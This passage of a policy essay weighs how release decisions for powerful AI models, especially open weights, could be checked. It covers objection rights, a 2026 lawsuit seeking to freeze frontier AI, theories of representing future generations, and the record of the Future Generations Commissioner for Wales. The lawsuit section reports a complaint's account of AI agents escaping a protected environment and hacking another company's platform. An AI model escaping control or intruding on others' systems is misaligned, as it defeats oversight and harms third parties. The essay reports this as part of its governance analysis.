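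A right to object costs money to use, so it favours groups that are already well organised, and a company could pay one of them to delay a competitor's launch. Planning law has had this problem for decades, for example when residents of wealthy suburbs object to new flats. For AI, the right should probably apply only to releases that could cause grave and irreversible harm, with short deadlines for both the objection and the ruling. Objectors should also have to point to some evidence that the company or the evaluator overlooked.

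Without such a right, people can still protest. In November 2025 the advocacy group Public Citizen published a letter demanding that OpenAI withdraw its already released video generator, Sora 2. A letter like this can attract attention, but OpenAI had no duty to answer it. The group went to court a year later.

### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

The nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

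The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. It opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. It quotes the defendants' leaders on the dangers of their products, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and argues that the defendants have no realistic plan for preventing the harm.

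Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful in their complaint. Two are developing AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that damage the health or comfort of a whole community. Cambridge's power to regulate laboratories came from a similar idea, since Massachusetts towns could act against nuisances that endangered public health.

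The nonprofits first have to show that they may sue. Under the Californian statute, a private claimant must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This argument has some chance, because California's Supreme Court accepted a comparable one in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The executives' warnings may also help. In an earlier Californian nuisance case, over lead paint, the manufacturers' promotion of a product they knew was dangerous counted against them. But a general warning about the future is weaker evidence than knowledge that a particular product is poisoning children.

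A court has advantages over the AI consultations as a check on release decisions. A judge can order a company to stop, is not paid by it and normally gives reasons in public. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents. The companies can answer the allegations and appeal, protections that Anthropic did not have in June.

The suit is also broad. Four unelected nonprofits are asking one state judge to halt work at five companies whose products people use worldwide. Patients who might benefit from a better model are not parties to the case. If the judge granted everything the nonprofits requested, the losers could fairly say that such a large question belongs to a legislature. The nonprofits can reply that legislatures have had years to answer it, and that the complaint asks the court to apply a law that California's legislature passed.

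Public officials have brought more limited claims. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards in place, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause. Eight other states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, which would be hard to prove to a judge. In a separate case, plaintiffs make the opposite complaint, accusing several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

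A judge would have much less to decide in a suit against one planned publication of weights. An association of clinics could present the evaluator's figures and request a two-month delay, and the company could explain why its users should not have to wait. But the clinics would have to learn of the plan in time to sue, and the company might not publish the risk summary required by California's SB 53 until it publishes the weights.

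## Can anyone speak for people who are not yet born?

An association of clinics can at least go to court if it learns of a planned release in time. People born in 2060 cannot sue, vote or answer a consultation in 2026, although a model published now may still affect them. Political theorists disagree about whether someone should act for such people. Most of them had the environment in mind rather than AI, but their argument fits an irreversible release fairly well:

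1. Whoever takes a decision owes the people it binds a voice in it, or at least a justification.
2. An irreversible release binds people who are not yet born.
3. Those people cannot speak for themselves now.
4. So someone should speak for them before the release.

Nobody disputes that the unborn cannot speak, and a blog post from Edinburgh University Press (2024) calls their voicelessness "insuperable". People disagree about almost everything else, including whether someone else should therefore speak for the unborn.

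Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, starts from the democratic principle that citizens should have a voice in the laws that bind them. Yet democracies tend to neglect future citizens, a bias Thompson calls presentism. Most people prefer to receive benefits soon, and politicians want results before their short terms end. International IDEA's *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (2026) also attributes this neglect to short electoral cycles, and to the difficulty of knowing what future people's interests will be. Thompson sees some benefit in presentism, because a government that answers to living voters is less likely to sacrifice them to someone's vision of a distant future.

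### Does a release bind people born later?

The political theorist Ludvig Beckman doubts that today's decisions govern later people in the way that would entitle them to a vote. In a chapter of *Representing the Absent* (Ruiz Fabri, Rosoux and Donati, 2023), he considers two ways a decision can subject people to it. It can claim authority over what they do, or it can expose them to coercion. A government in 2026 may well do neither to people in 2090, who will have their own parliament and police. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, adds that burdening people is not the same as governing them. A factory that fouls a river burdens the village downstream without governing it. Governing requires de facto authority, which means roughly that people actually live under the decision-maker's rule. Beckman thinks the living are unlikely ever to have such authority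 over later generations.

If people earn a vote only by being subject to an authority, he is probably right that the unborn have not earned one. A company that publishes a model's weights has even less authority over people in 2090 than today's parliament has. But the first premise supports a claim to some influence, which is less than a vote. The clinics' patients have that claim even though they do not have to obey the company, and being born later does not seem to cancel it.

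The second premise is true only of the few releases with lasting effects, and many of the people those releases would bind are already alive. A child who is six in 2026 cannot vote now but will be 40 in 2060. Thompson counts children among the people whom presentism harms. The job of a spokesperson for the future of AI is less mysterious than it sounds, because it would partly involve speaking for children now in primary school.

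### Harm to people who would not otherwise exist

People further in the future raise a stranger difficulty, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes one of Parfit's examples, in which a community can either conserve its resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people live better for a while, but their distant descendants live worse and seem to have an obvious complaint. Yet the choice also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. After two or three centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. If these people's lives are worth living, the community has not made them worse off, because they would otherwise never have existed.

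A widely used AI model would also change where people work and whom they meet, and therefore who is born later. Someone injured in 2250 by a weapon whose recipe got out through a 2026 release might never have been born without that release. Beckman's chapter raises this as an objection to including later people under the all-affected principle, if being affected means being worse off than one would otherwise have been. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we cannot affect people several generations away, and welcomes the result because the principle then does not require anyone to include them.

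Few people conclude from this that using everything up is fine. One response is to judge outcomes impersonally, so that a world with worse lives is worse even if no particular person is worse off. Some theories of this kind imply what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Thompson adds a practical objection that voters care about whether they make people worse off and may not do much for an abstract total of well-being.

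The problem does not arise for the six-year-old, who already exists, and it matters less for people born next year than for people born in 2250. It might also be possible to have a spokesperson protect something that does not belong to any particular person, as Thompson proposes.

### Nobody can appoint or dismiss the spokesperson

The living could owe later people something even if no one can represent those people. *Political Representation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out four views of representation distinguished by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. The formal view concerns how representatives get their position (authorisation) and how the people they represent can punish them for doing the job badly (accountability). On the descriptive view, representatives resemble the people they represent. On the symbolic view, they stand for those people, as a monarch may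 stand for a country. On the substantive view, they act in those people's interest.

A proxy for people not yet born completely fails the formal test of representation. Nobody born in 2060 can appoint the proxy, and by the time they could complain, the proxy will have retired or died. Any resemblance between the proxy and future people is a guess, and a proxy who only symbolizes them does not have to do anything. The remaining option is to act in their interest, which a proxy can attempt, though the people it is meant to benefit cannot confirm that it worked.

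Beckman's 2025 paper argues that some claims to represent people can be legitimate by democratic standards without authorisation. A familiar example outside politics is the guardian of a small child. The child did not choose the guardian, but a court can dismiss a bad one, and the child grows up and can say what went wrong. *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning* (2022) looks for representatives whom later people could hypothetically accept. That is a sensible way to choose between candidates, and it would rule out a company's sales director. But living people decide among themselves what later people would accept.

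A proxy must also guess what later people will want. Thompson concedes that they may not care for national parks or need renewable fuels. Some guesses are safe, since nobody is likely to want toxic chemicals or chronic disease. It is much harder to guess whether people in 2060 would want a particular model's weights to be public. They might be grateful for a tool that no company can withdraw, or they might regret the release because attackers had used the model against hospitals for thirty years.

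### Reserved seats and powers to delay

In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving some seats in parliament for representatives of the future, elected by members of environmental organisations. Those members would have two votes while everyone else had one. Ekeli (2009), in *Constitutional Experiments*, objects to the extra vote and to letting a single movement decide who speaks for posterity. Dobson suggested that the members could give up their ordinary vote, which answers only the first objection. The second problem would be worse with AI, because people who want powerful models withheld and people who want them published can both claim to be protecting the future. Whoever listed the eligible organisations would therefore largely decide the result.

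Ekeli had earlier suggested giving every citizen a second vote, to elect perhaps 5 per cent of legislators from parties devoted to the future. Thompson replies that the government would then have to decide which parties qualified. He thinks any such scheme must fail because it tries to make these legislators look like ordinary representatives when they have no constituents.

In *Constitutional Experiments*, Ekeli proposes a new power for ordinary legislators without changing how seats are allocated. If at least a third of them believed that a bill could seriously harm later generations, they could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum one to two years later. They would first have to present a plausible case for the harm. Their opponents would then carry the burden of proof, and could ask a constitutional court to reject the delay. The majority could still pass the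 bill eventually. Ekeli admits that a minority might use the power merely to obstruct, but it would have to argue publicly about later generations, and voters could punish an obvious abuse.

Ekeli's rule, which lets a third of legislators delay a bill, is better than reserved seats because voters can dismiss the people who hold the power. But it would work badly for AI releases in the United States, where a company needs no new law to publish weights. A third of the Senate could delay a bill restricting publication, perhaps in the name of future patients, and the company could publish in the meantime. To protect future people's choice, the power to delay would have to apply to publication itself.

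### Pensions that depend on the future

*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by John and MacAskill, proposes more ambitious changes. It starts from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future matters enormously because so many people may live in it. Three of its four proposals are moderate. Governments would set up independent research institutes to report on long-term trends. They would also convene permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and well paid, who would serve for about two years and give non-binding advice. And they would publish "posterity impact statements" on laws with significant long-term effects, much as they already do for environmental effects.

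The US Office of Technology Assessment is a precedent for the research institutes. It produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. Congress abolished it even though, according to one analysis that John and MacAskill cite, its work on synthetic fuels had helped save about $60 billion.

Their fourth proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations, which would have to agree to every law. Its members would also be chosen by lottery, with some places for experts. Their pensions would depend on how well things had turned out decades later. The house's members at that time might set the amount, knowing that their own successors would judge them in the same way. *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* proposes a futures assembly with similar incentives.

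Backward-looking pensions are the closest anyone has come to making a proxy accountable to later people. But those people still have no say in who represents them, and cutting a pension in 2060 cannot undo the release of weights that the house let a company publish in 2026. Judging the house in hindsight may also be unfair, because a house that prevented a disaster would have trouble proving it.

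Giving such a house a veto raises a further problem. John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one, and to have the same moral value. A representative who could set that number against living voters would win every argument, and Thompson is glad that democracy prevents this. John and MacAskill partly guard against it by giving the living their own house and a constitution that protects basic rights. They call the upper house speculative, and infer from the fate of commissioners in Israel and Hungary that strong powers for such bodies do not yet survive a change of government.

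### Thompson's trustee and the choice to publish

Thompson would give the proxy a narrower job. His trustees would protect later citizens' ability to decide for themselves through working democratic institutions, rather than guess what those citizens want. He adapts a rule from John Locke, who allowed people to take land as long as they left "enough and as good" for others. The living may govern as they like if they leave their successors at least as much capacity for self-government as they have. A more demanding version would require them to leave as much as they can without reducing their own.

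This handles two of the earlier difficulties well. The trustee does not need to know what later people will prefer, and the duty does not depend on who will exist, because it protects whoever the citizens turn out to be. It does assume that they will want to govern themselves. They might prefer a dictator, but it is hard to object that nobody asked them, because that objection assumes people should have a say in how they are governed.

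The trustees could be a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens, and Thompson thinks the assembly would have more legitimacy. They could temporarily stop a government action that would seriously damage later citizens' ability to govern themselves, but a court would have to review the challenge. They could also demand a posterity impact statement, in which the government would have to show that the action was necessary to carry out what current citizens want, and that no option that restricted later citizens less would achieve this at reasonable cost. Thompson calls these powers speculative gestures rather than concrete proposals.

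He was writing about governments, but the idea also applies to a company that wants to publish weights. While the company hosts the model, later voters can still decide whether the weights should be public, but they lose that choice once the company publishes them. The trustee can therefore argue for waiting without claiming to know whether people in 2060 will want open models.

Not every publication wrongs future generations. Publishing a small translation model also removes a choice, but it does not affect anyone's ability to govern themselves. Thompson's trustee should object when a model could seriously damage that ability, for example by helping someone rig elections or kill so many people that the state breaks down. The clinics are a borderline case. An attack on their booking systems harms patients but leaves parliament intact, so on its own it might fall outside the trustee's job.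 If the same model can also get into electoral registers, the trustee has a reason to step in.

Thompson's idea does not favour keeping a model closed for good either. A consistent trustee would also object if sole use of a very powerful model put one firm beyond later citizens' control. The trustee would want some public body to be able to order publication or end the firm's exclusive control of the model.

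The test of the less restrictive alternative is the most useful part for AI. Suppose the company says it must publish the flaw-finding model so that clinics can repair their software. The trustee can answer that clinics could make the same repairs with hosted access, which would leave the decision about the weights open. If the company instead says foreign hospitals need a copy no government can switch off, hosted access would not meet that need, as the events of June showed. The trustee would then have to weigh the hospitals' security against the loss of the choice about the weights.

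### Delay also costs later people

Waiting can also harm later people, though so far the proxy has mostly argued for it. Ekeli admits that people give up benefits while they wait. He also gives a case in which a majority wants more nuclear power to spare later generations some global warming, while a minority opposes it because of the risks it would leave those generations. A spokesperson for future people could honestly join either side.

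Delaying an AI release would delay medical and scientific gains. Suppose a model would lead to a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. If the cure comes a year late, about 100,000 people die who could have lived. Nearly all of them are alive today, while someone born in 2060 gets the cure either way.

Later people lose more if delay slows research in general. If every discovery comes a year late, a patient in 2060 gets the medicine that would have been available in 2059, and every later generation is also a year behind. Some losses are also permanent. A vaccine that arrives a year after an epidemic can't save the people who died in it, and the children they would have had are never born.

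The non-identity problem applies to arguments both for and against release. Anyone who dismisses a warning about people in 2250 because those people would not exist without the release must also dismiss the promise of cures for them.

Some people think that later generations need no special protection, because they will inherit more knowledge and better technology. Thompson doubts that this is reasonable compensation for massive, irreversible damage. That doubt seems right for a catastrophe, but it is less convincing for a release with a tiny chance of serious harm and a good chance of speeding up medicine. A proxy who blocked many such releases would leave later people worse off.

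These losses are a stronger argument against withholding a model altogether than against hosting it and keeping the weights private, since researchers can use a hosted model to look for the same cure. Some researchers could not use a hosted model, however. Privacy law may stop a hospital from sending patients' records to a company's servers, for example, and a laboratory may need to alter the model itself. The fair comparison is between the benefits that published weights would add to hosted access during the delay and the harm the delay might prevent.

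A proxy whose only duty is to warn will tend to leave out what people would lose by waiting. An impact statement should therefore have to estimate those losses, and a proxy's power to delay needs a time limit as much as a government's does. If the proxy asks for 60 days so that clinics can make their repairs, everyone can check on the sixtieth day whether they have made them, but a request to wait until society is ready has no clear end.

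### What a proxy can and cannot supply

Beckman's other objection applies even to a proxy who does all of this well. In a democracy, people control the constitution as well as ordinary policy, so they decide what their institutions may decide. Beckman argues that including people who lack this constitutional power adds nothing to democratic legitimacy, just as free elections under a colonial power do not make a colony democratic. People not yet born cannot have that power now, because only the living can stage a revolution, and a proxy's legal powers depend on what living judges and officials recognise as law.

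The all-or-nothing part of Beckman's argument seems too strict. A colony with an elected council that can delay the governor's decrees is still not a democracy, but its people have somewhat more reason to accept a decree the council has examined than one it never saw. Beckman also separates democratic legitimacy from justice between generations, and accepts that justice might be a reason to have institutions that represent future people.

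A proxy can make future people harder to forget. Thompson notes that a role can change how its holder thinks and acts, so someone whose job is to ask what a release would do in thirty years will probably ask more often than a product manager would. Asking achieves little if the company can ignore the question. If the company has to answer in writing before the release, outsiders can check the answer, and people in 2060 can read why it went ahead. If the proxy can also delay the release, there is time for a bad answer to change the decision. Wales already has a future generations commissioner, a public officer whose job is to defend the interests of people not yet born.

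If the proxy raised no objection, the company could truthfully say that someone had examined the long-term risks and found them acceptable, but not that later generations had consented to the release.

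## What has the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales achieved, and could such an office act on AI?

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has helped change how some public bodies plan, but cannot stop any of their decisions and has no authority over private companies. If a Welsh company planned to publish the weights of a dangerous model, the commissioner could write to it but could not prevent the release. The office has been running for ten years, so it still offers useful evidence of what a proxy for later generations does in practice.

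### The duties in the Welsh Act

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals, including a healthier, a more equal and a more prosperous Wales. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, counts 55 public bodies that must work towards all seven. They include the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards and the National Museum. Each body publishes its own objectives, must act to meet them, and reports on its progress every year. It also has to take account of five "ways of working":

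- long-term: balancing short-term needs against the ability to meet later ones;
- prevention: acting to stop problems from arising or getting worse;
- integration: considering how its objectives affect the seven goals and other bodies' objectives;
- collaboration: working with anyone who could help it meet its objectives;
- involvement: bringing in people who have an interest in the goals and who reflect the area's diversity.

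The Act regulates how a public body decides much more than what it decides. For example, a health board that wants to close a small hospital should consider who will need it in 20 years and ask local people what they think. Once the board has done that properly, it may close the hospital.

The Act does not cover private companies or universities, but some organisations outside it have taken up its ideas. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Act's first decade by theEquality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament), mentions the Football Association of Wales and the Principality Building Society.

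The Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for a seven-year term under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, after consulting a committee of the Senedd. Sophie Howe served from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker will serve until 2030. The commissioner must act as a guardian of "the ability of future generations to meet their needs", which is close to the job of Thompson's trustee.

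The commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review, an investigation into how well a public body takes account of the long-term effects of its actions. The body must take part, supply evidence and then take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on a different course. It must publish its response. Walker told the committee that bodies have to respond to his recommendations but do not have to carry them out. Meta similarly has to respond to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations but does not have to adopt them, though no statute requires it to respond.

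Howe carried out two of these reviews, one on public procurement in 2020 and one on the Welsh Government's use of the Act in 2022. Walker announced a third, on energy, in July 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026).

### How much did the commissioner count in the M4 decision?

Howe's best-known intervention was against a new stretch of the M4 motorway south of Newport, which the Welsh Government had long planned to relieve one of the worst bottlenecks in Wales. The road would have cost about £1.6 billion and crossed the Gwent Levels, a wetland with several protected wildlife sites. Howe objected in public and at the planning inquiry, arguing that the government had misread the Act by treating environmental damage as something it could trade for economic gain. The inquiry's inspector recommended building the road, but the first minister,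 Mark Drakeford, rejected the project in June 2019.

An opinion piece in Nation.Cymru says Drakeford refused the road because of the environment and cost. It recalls that Howe praised the decision, while people who expected the road to attract investment criticised it severely. In his decision letter, Drakeford treated the cost as enough to refuse the road. He added that he would have refused it even if the money had been available, because he gave the environmental harm more weight than the inspector did.

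Howe may well have influenced the second ground. She had spent two years telling ministers that their own law favoured refusing the road, and a first minister who wanted to refuse could cite an independent officer in support. But environmental groups had fought the road for much longer, and Drakeford's first ground would have been enough without her. The M4 decision is therefore evidence that a commissioner can strengthen one side of an already close argument, but not that she could have stopped a road that ministers wanted and could afford.

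The question had returned by October 2026, when the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales warned ministers not to take Wales backwards, shortly before the new Welsh Government's announcement on the M4. Drakeford's refusal had left his successors free to reverse it, much like a company that keeps a model's weights private can publish them later. If he had approved the road, they could not have recovered the wetland underneath it.

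### What the Senedd committee found

The committee took evidence from May to December 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. It thought the Act important and ambitious, but found that public bodies had implemented it too slowly and with mixed results.

The Auditor General for Wales, Adrian Crompton, who examines how public bodies apply the Act, had reached a similar view in April 2025. He found that the Act was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning, but that some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought and it was not producing the intended change across the whole system. He singled out the health service as having some way to go. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* quotes Walker as being "frustrated at progress".

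Spending on prevention illustrates the difficulty. Health boards and councils with overspent budgets tend to cut preventive services, which would save money later, because the law does not require them to provide these services. Walker recommended that the government reserve money for prevention and increase the amount over time. Crompton recommended gentler ways to encourage such spending. The government rejected both recommendations. It said that it tries to avoid earmarking funds because this limits how institutions manage their budgets, and that prevention should influence every decision, which makes spending on it hard to separate from other spending. The committee did not accept the second argument and asked the next government to reconsider Crompton's recommendation, but neither the committee nor the commissioner could make ministers agree.

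The people who administer the Act know it much better than the public it is supposed to involve. Nearly 350 people took part in the committee's discussions around Wales, and most had barely heard of the Act, though they liked its aims once they were explained. By contrast, nearly 80 per cent of the stakeholders who answered the commissioner's own survey said they understood it at least fairly well. Many participants in the committee's discussions described consultations as tokenistic. One complained that the council listened only on minor matters, such as choosing park benches, which is very close to Arnstein's story about the playgrounds.

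### A commissioner without teeth

Critics repeatedly told the committee that the Act lacks enforcement power. Several pointed out that nobody had successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision, and one group cited failed attempts to stop new fast-food outlets. Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, thought courts could enforce some of the duties, including the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But these duties are procedural, so a court that found a breach would usually tell the body to decide again, and the body could then reach the same decision by following the proper procedure. Mick Antoniw, a former Welsh minister who sits on the committee, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", according to the Caerphilly Observer.

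The commissioner's funding is another weakness. Calvin Jones, an economist, told the committee that the office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Reviews under section 20 cost extra. The office used to save for them in quieter years, but a change in accounting rules now prevents it from keeping reserves, so it depends on ministers for the money to investigate public bodies, including the ministers themselves. The committee called this unacceptable. The appointment process also attracts some suspicion. Labour ministers appointed Walker, and the Nation.Cymru article describes him as "another Labour insider". That does not show that he has been lenient with anyone, but a different method of appointment would make the suspicion easier to answer.

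Two of the committee's proposals would change the office most. The committee wanted the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges against public bodies whose decisions go against the Act's principles and goals. It also wanted the government to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner directly, with the law in place by early 2029 so that it would apply to Walker's successor.

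These proposals are fairly cautious. In the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), the committee's chair, Jenny Rathbone, called for "real teeth". But in its report the committee favours an "evolutionary approach" and warns that much stronger enforcement could damage the commissioner's relationship with public bodies. A right to go to court seems a good compromise. The commissioner could force a hearing on a bad decision, but a judge would decide whether the public body had broken the law.

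### The case for persuasion

Several of the people who know the Act best would keep it mostly as it is. Jane Davidson, the former minister who first proposed it, sees it as a constitutional framework and opposes penalties for individuals. Crompton and Howe would also rather change the culture of public bodies than punish them. The Welsh NHS Confederation and others feared that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with minimal compliance. This worry is reasonable because a health board that expects a lawsuit will ask its lawyers to write a paragraph on future generations, and may give the subject no further thought.

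Howe added that she had sometimes got a body to act just by threatening a review. She still wanted the power to apply to a court when a body failed to comply with what a review required.

In *A year of impact powering change*, the commissioner's office reports that it gave expert advice 492 times in 2025–26. It also reports that every Public Services Board, a local partnership of councils, health boards and other services, is now assessing the risks of climate change, compared with half before Walker's 2025 report, and that a scheme supplying Welsh vegetables to schools grew from six local authorities to 18.

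These are real changes, though it is hard to tell how many the office caused. Some boards would probably have assessed climate risks anyway, and several witnesses, including Howe, acknowledged that it is difficult to trace any decision to the Act. *Cymru Can*, the commissioner's briefing for the new government, states that public bodies have adopted 22 per cent of the 2025 recommendations and accepted another 30 per cent. Like the Oversight Board's figures, this count gives easy and hard recommendations the same weight. Many of the listed successes, such as more employers paying a living wage, mainly help people alive now. They may benefit later generations too, but they are little evidence of whether the commissioner can win when later people's interests conflict with those of today's voters.

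Labour had led the Welsh Government since devolution in 1999 but lost control of it in the May 2026 election. Plaid Cymru, which now leads the government, had promised to review the Act and work with the commissioner so that it makes a measurable difference. The first minister, Rhun ap Iorwerth, hopes that "longer-term thinking" will be a hallmark of his government, according to Cwmbran Life. Walker asked ministers for an updated response to his recommendations by 1 November. They do not appear to have published one by early December, and it is unclear whether they support a power to bring legal challenges.

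### Israel, Hungary and the United Nations

Two other countries gave similar offices more power, and neither office kept it.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, to run it. Shoham could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills that would affect later generations. He could also delay a bill by asking for time to prepare his comments. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it later abolished the post. Two academics told the Senedd committee that the commission's considerable powers had led to its closure.

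Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2007, and parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, the following year. Fülöp investigated complaints from the public and could ask authorities to suspend permits that threatened serious environmental damage. He could also tell public or private polluters to stop, and go to court if they refused. In 2012 Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into a single office, where a deputy with less independence took over the work on future generations.

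| | Wales | Hungary, 2008–2011 | Israel, 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the officeholder? | Ministers | Parliament | Parliament |
| Could the office delay a decision? | No | It could ask authorities to suspend permits | It could in effect delay bills |
| Did it have power over private companies? | No | Yes, over environmental damage | No |
| What happened to it? | Still operating; the government has promised a review of the Act | Became a deputy's post with weaker powers | Abolished |

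John and MacAskill's inference that such powers do not yet survive a change of government seems plausible for Israel, but less clearly so for Hungary. Hungary's government had won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and was rewriting the whole constitution, so Fülöp might have lost his independence even with much weaker powers. The Welsh office's survival is also limited evidence, because the party that created it stayed in government for the office's first ten years and the 2026 election brought the first change of government it had faced.

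Wales has had more success in spreading the idea abroad. Howe has advised more than 30 governments since she left office, according to the Nation.Cymru article. On 22 September 2024, members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) credits the Welsh Act with helping to bring it about. Governments promised in the declaration to take account of the needs of future generations and to govern new technologies in ways that limit their risks. But the declaration is not legally binding, and nobody can use it to delay a decision. A government that wanted to hold back an AI model could cite the declaration, but it would need a domestic law to stop the release.

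### What the Welsh office has said about AI

AI is one of the office's stated areas of focus, but its public statements have mostly been about how people in Wales will use the technology and who might lose from it. *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), a summary of the office's strategy, describes hopes for improvements in healthcare, transport and education. It also notes that almost one in five people in Wales lack basic digital skills, and that automation threatens younger people and women more.

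In November 2026, Walker became more forceful and called on the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). Wales already had more data-centre capacity in 2024 than any other part of Great Britain outside London, according to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026), and developers plan many more sites. The countryside charity CPRW has backed the pause (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

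The Act is more useful here because a data centre needs planning permission, which comes from councils and ministers who have duties under it. Ministers can also take over an application themselves. Earlier in November, they did this for a huge data centre in Cardiff, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to consider it (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). This was before Walker called for a pause, so his call did not prompt the decision.

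The pause would have little effect on which models companies release, since they can train and host them in other countries. A council could not use planning permission to influence releases either, because planning conditions must concern land use, not what a company does with its model weights.

The Welsh Language Commissioner has firmer authority over AI than Walker, because the Language Commissioner can set and enforce standards, while Walker has none comparable to enforce. The Language Commissioner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language* tells organisations that use AI to serve the public to test their systems in Welsh and be open about how they work. Organisations with duties under the standards cannot use AI as an excuse for breaking them.

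### An open-weight release in Cardiff

Suppose the company with the flaw-finding model has its head office in Cardiff. On 5 January it announces that it will publish the weights on 1 March. As before, the clinics need about two months with the hosted model to make repairs. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has eight weeks to act and can use the following powers, most of which are listed on the commissioner's website.

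| Power | What the commissioner could do | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise "any other person" whose actions may contribute to the Act's goals | Write to the company and suggest that it host the model for two months first | The company need not reply |
| Advise and encourage public bodies | Urge health boards to help clinics repair their booking systems | The weights still go online on 1 March |
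| Carry out research | Study what open-weight releases could do to public services | The company can refuse to share its test results |
| Conduct a section 20 review | Investigate how ministers dealt with the company, for instance if they gave it a grant | Only public bodies have to take part, and eight weeks is very short |
| Make recommendations | Tell ministers to attach conditions to such grants | Ministers may refuse if they give a reason |
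| Publish a future generations report | Criticise the release and recommend safeguards | The next report is due in 2029 |

The advice to health boards would probably do the most good. Patients need working booking systems whether or not the company publishes, and the boards already have a duty to consider prevention. But the advice would help only clinics in Wales, and many of them are independent practices that a board cannot simply instruct.

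Public money might influence the company itself. A health board could refuse to buy the hosted service from any developer that publishes weights before clinics have had time to make repairs, and ministers could attach the same condition to grants. The commissioner could recommend both. This would work only on a company that wanted Welsh contracts or grants, and a developer with customers worldwide might not care about them.

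He could also go to the newspapers. As an independent public officer, he would get more attention than a single clinic, and the company might agree to wait. If it did not, he could do nothing more. The Senedd committee's proposed right to bring legal challenges would not help, because it would apply only to decisions by public bodies.

The commissioner's lack of information may be a greater problem than his lack of power. He would have no right to see the evaluator's unpublished findings, and his office was not set up to assess them. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to answer one question about one company. Even a well-founded objection from Walker would have to rely on someone else's work.

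### What the law would have to add

For such an office to act on an AI release, a new law would have to give it at least the following:

- **Authority over private developers.** This should cover only releases that could cause grave and irreversible harm.
- **Notice.** A developer would have to tell the office about a planned publication of weights well in advance, perhaps 90 days.
- **Information.** The office would need to see evaluators' findings in confidence, and have the money to employ people who understand them.
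- **A right to an answer.** The developer would have to reply in public to the commissioner's objections before publishing, and not several months later.
- **A short power to delay.** The commissioner could hold up publication for a fixed period, and would have to persuade a judge to extend it.
- **Independence from ministers.** Parliament would appoint and fund the commissioner, as the Senedd committee has proposed for Wales.

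The Senedd probably could not pass this law by itself. The UK Parliament keeps power over national security, export controls, internet services and product safety, and a rule on publishing weights could fall under any of these. A purely Welsh rule would also be easy to avoid, since a company in Cardiff could move to Bristol and keep most of its staff.

The case against giving a commissioner these powers is serious. Nobody elects the commissioner, and an officer whose job is to worry about the future may ask for delay too readily. Walker's proposed pause on data centres, for example, would last until guidance and safeguards exist, with no deadline for ministers to produce them. A similarly open-ended objection to an AI model could keep it from hospitals and researchers for years. The fixed period and the judge would limit that danger, as would a duty to publish an estimate of what people would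 lose by waiting.

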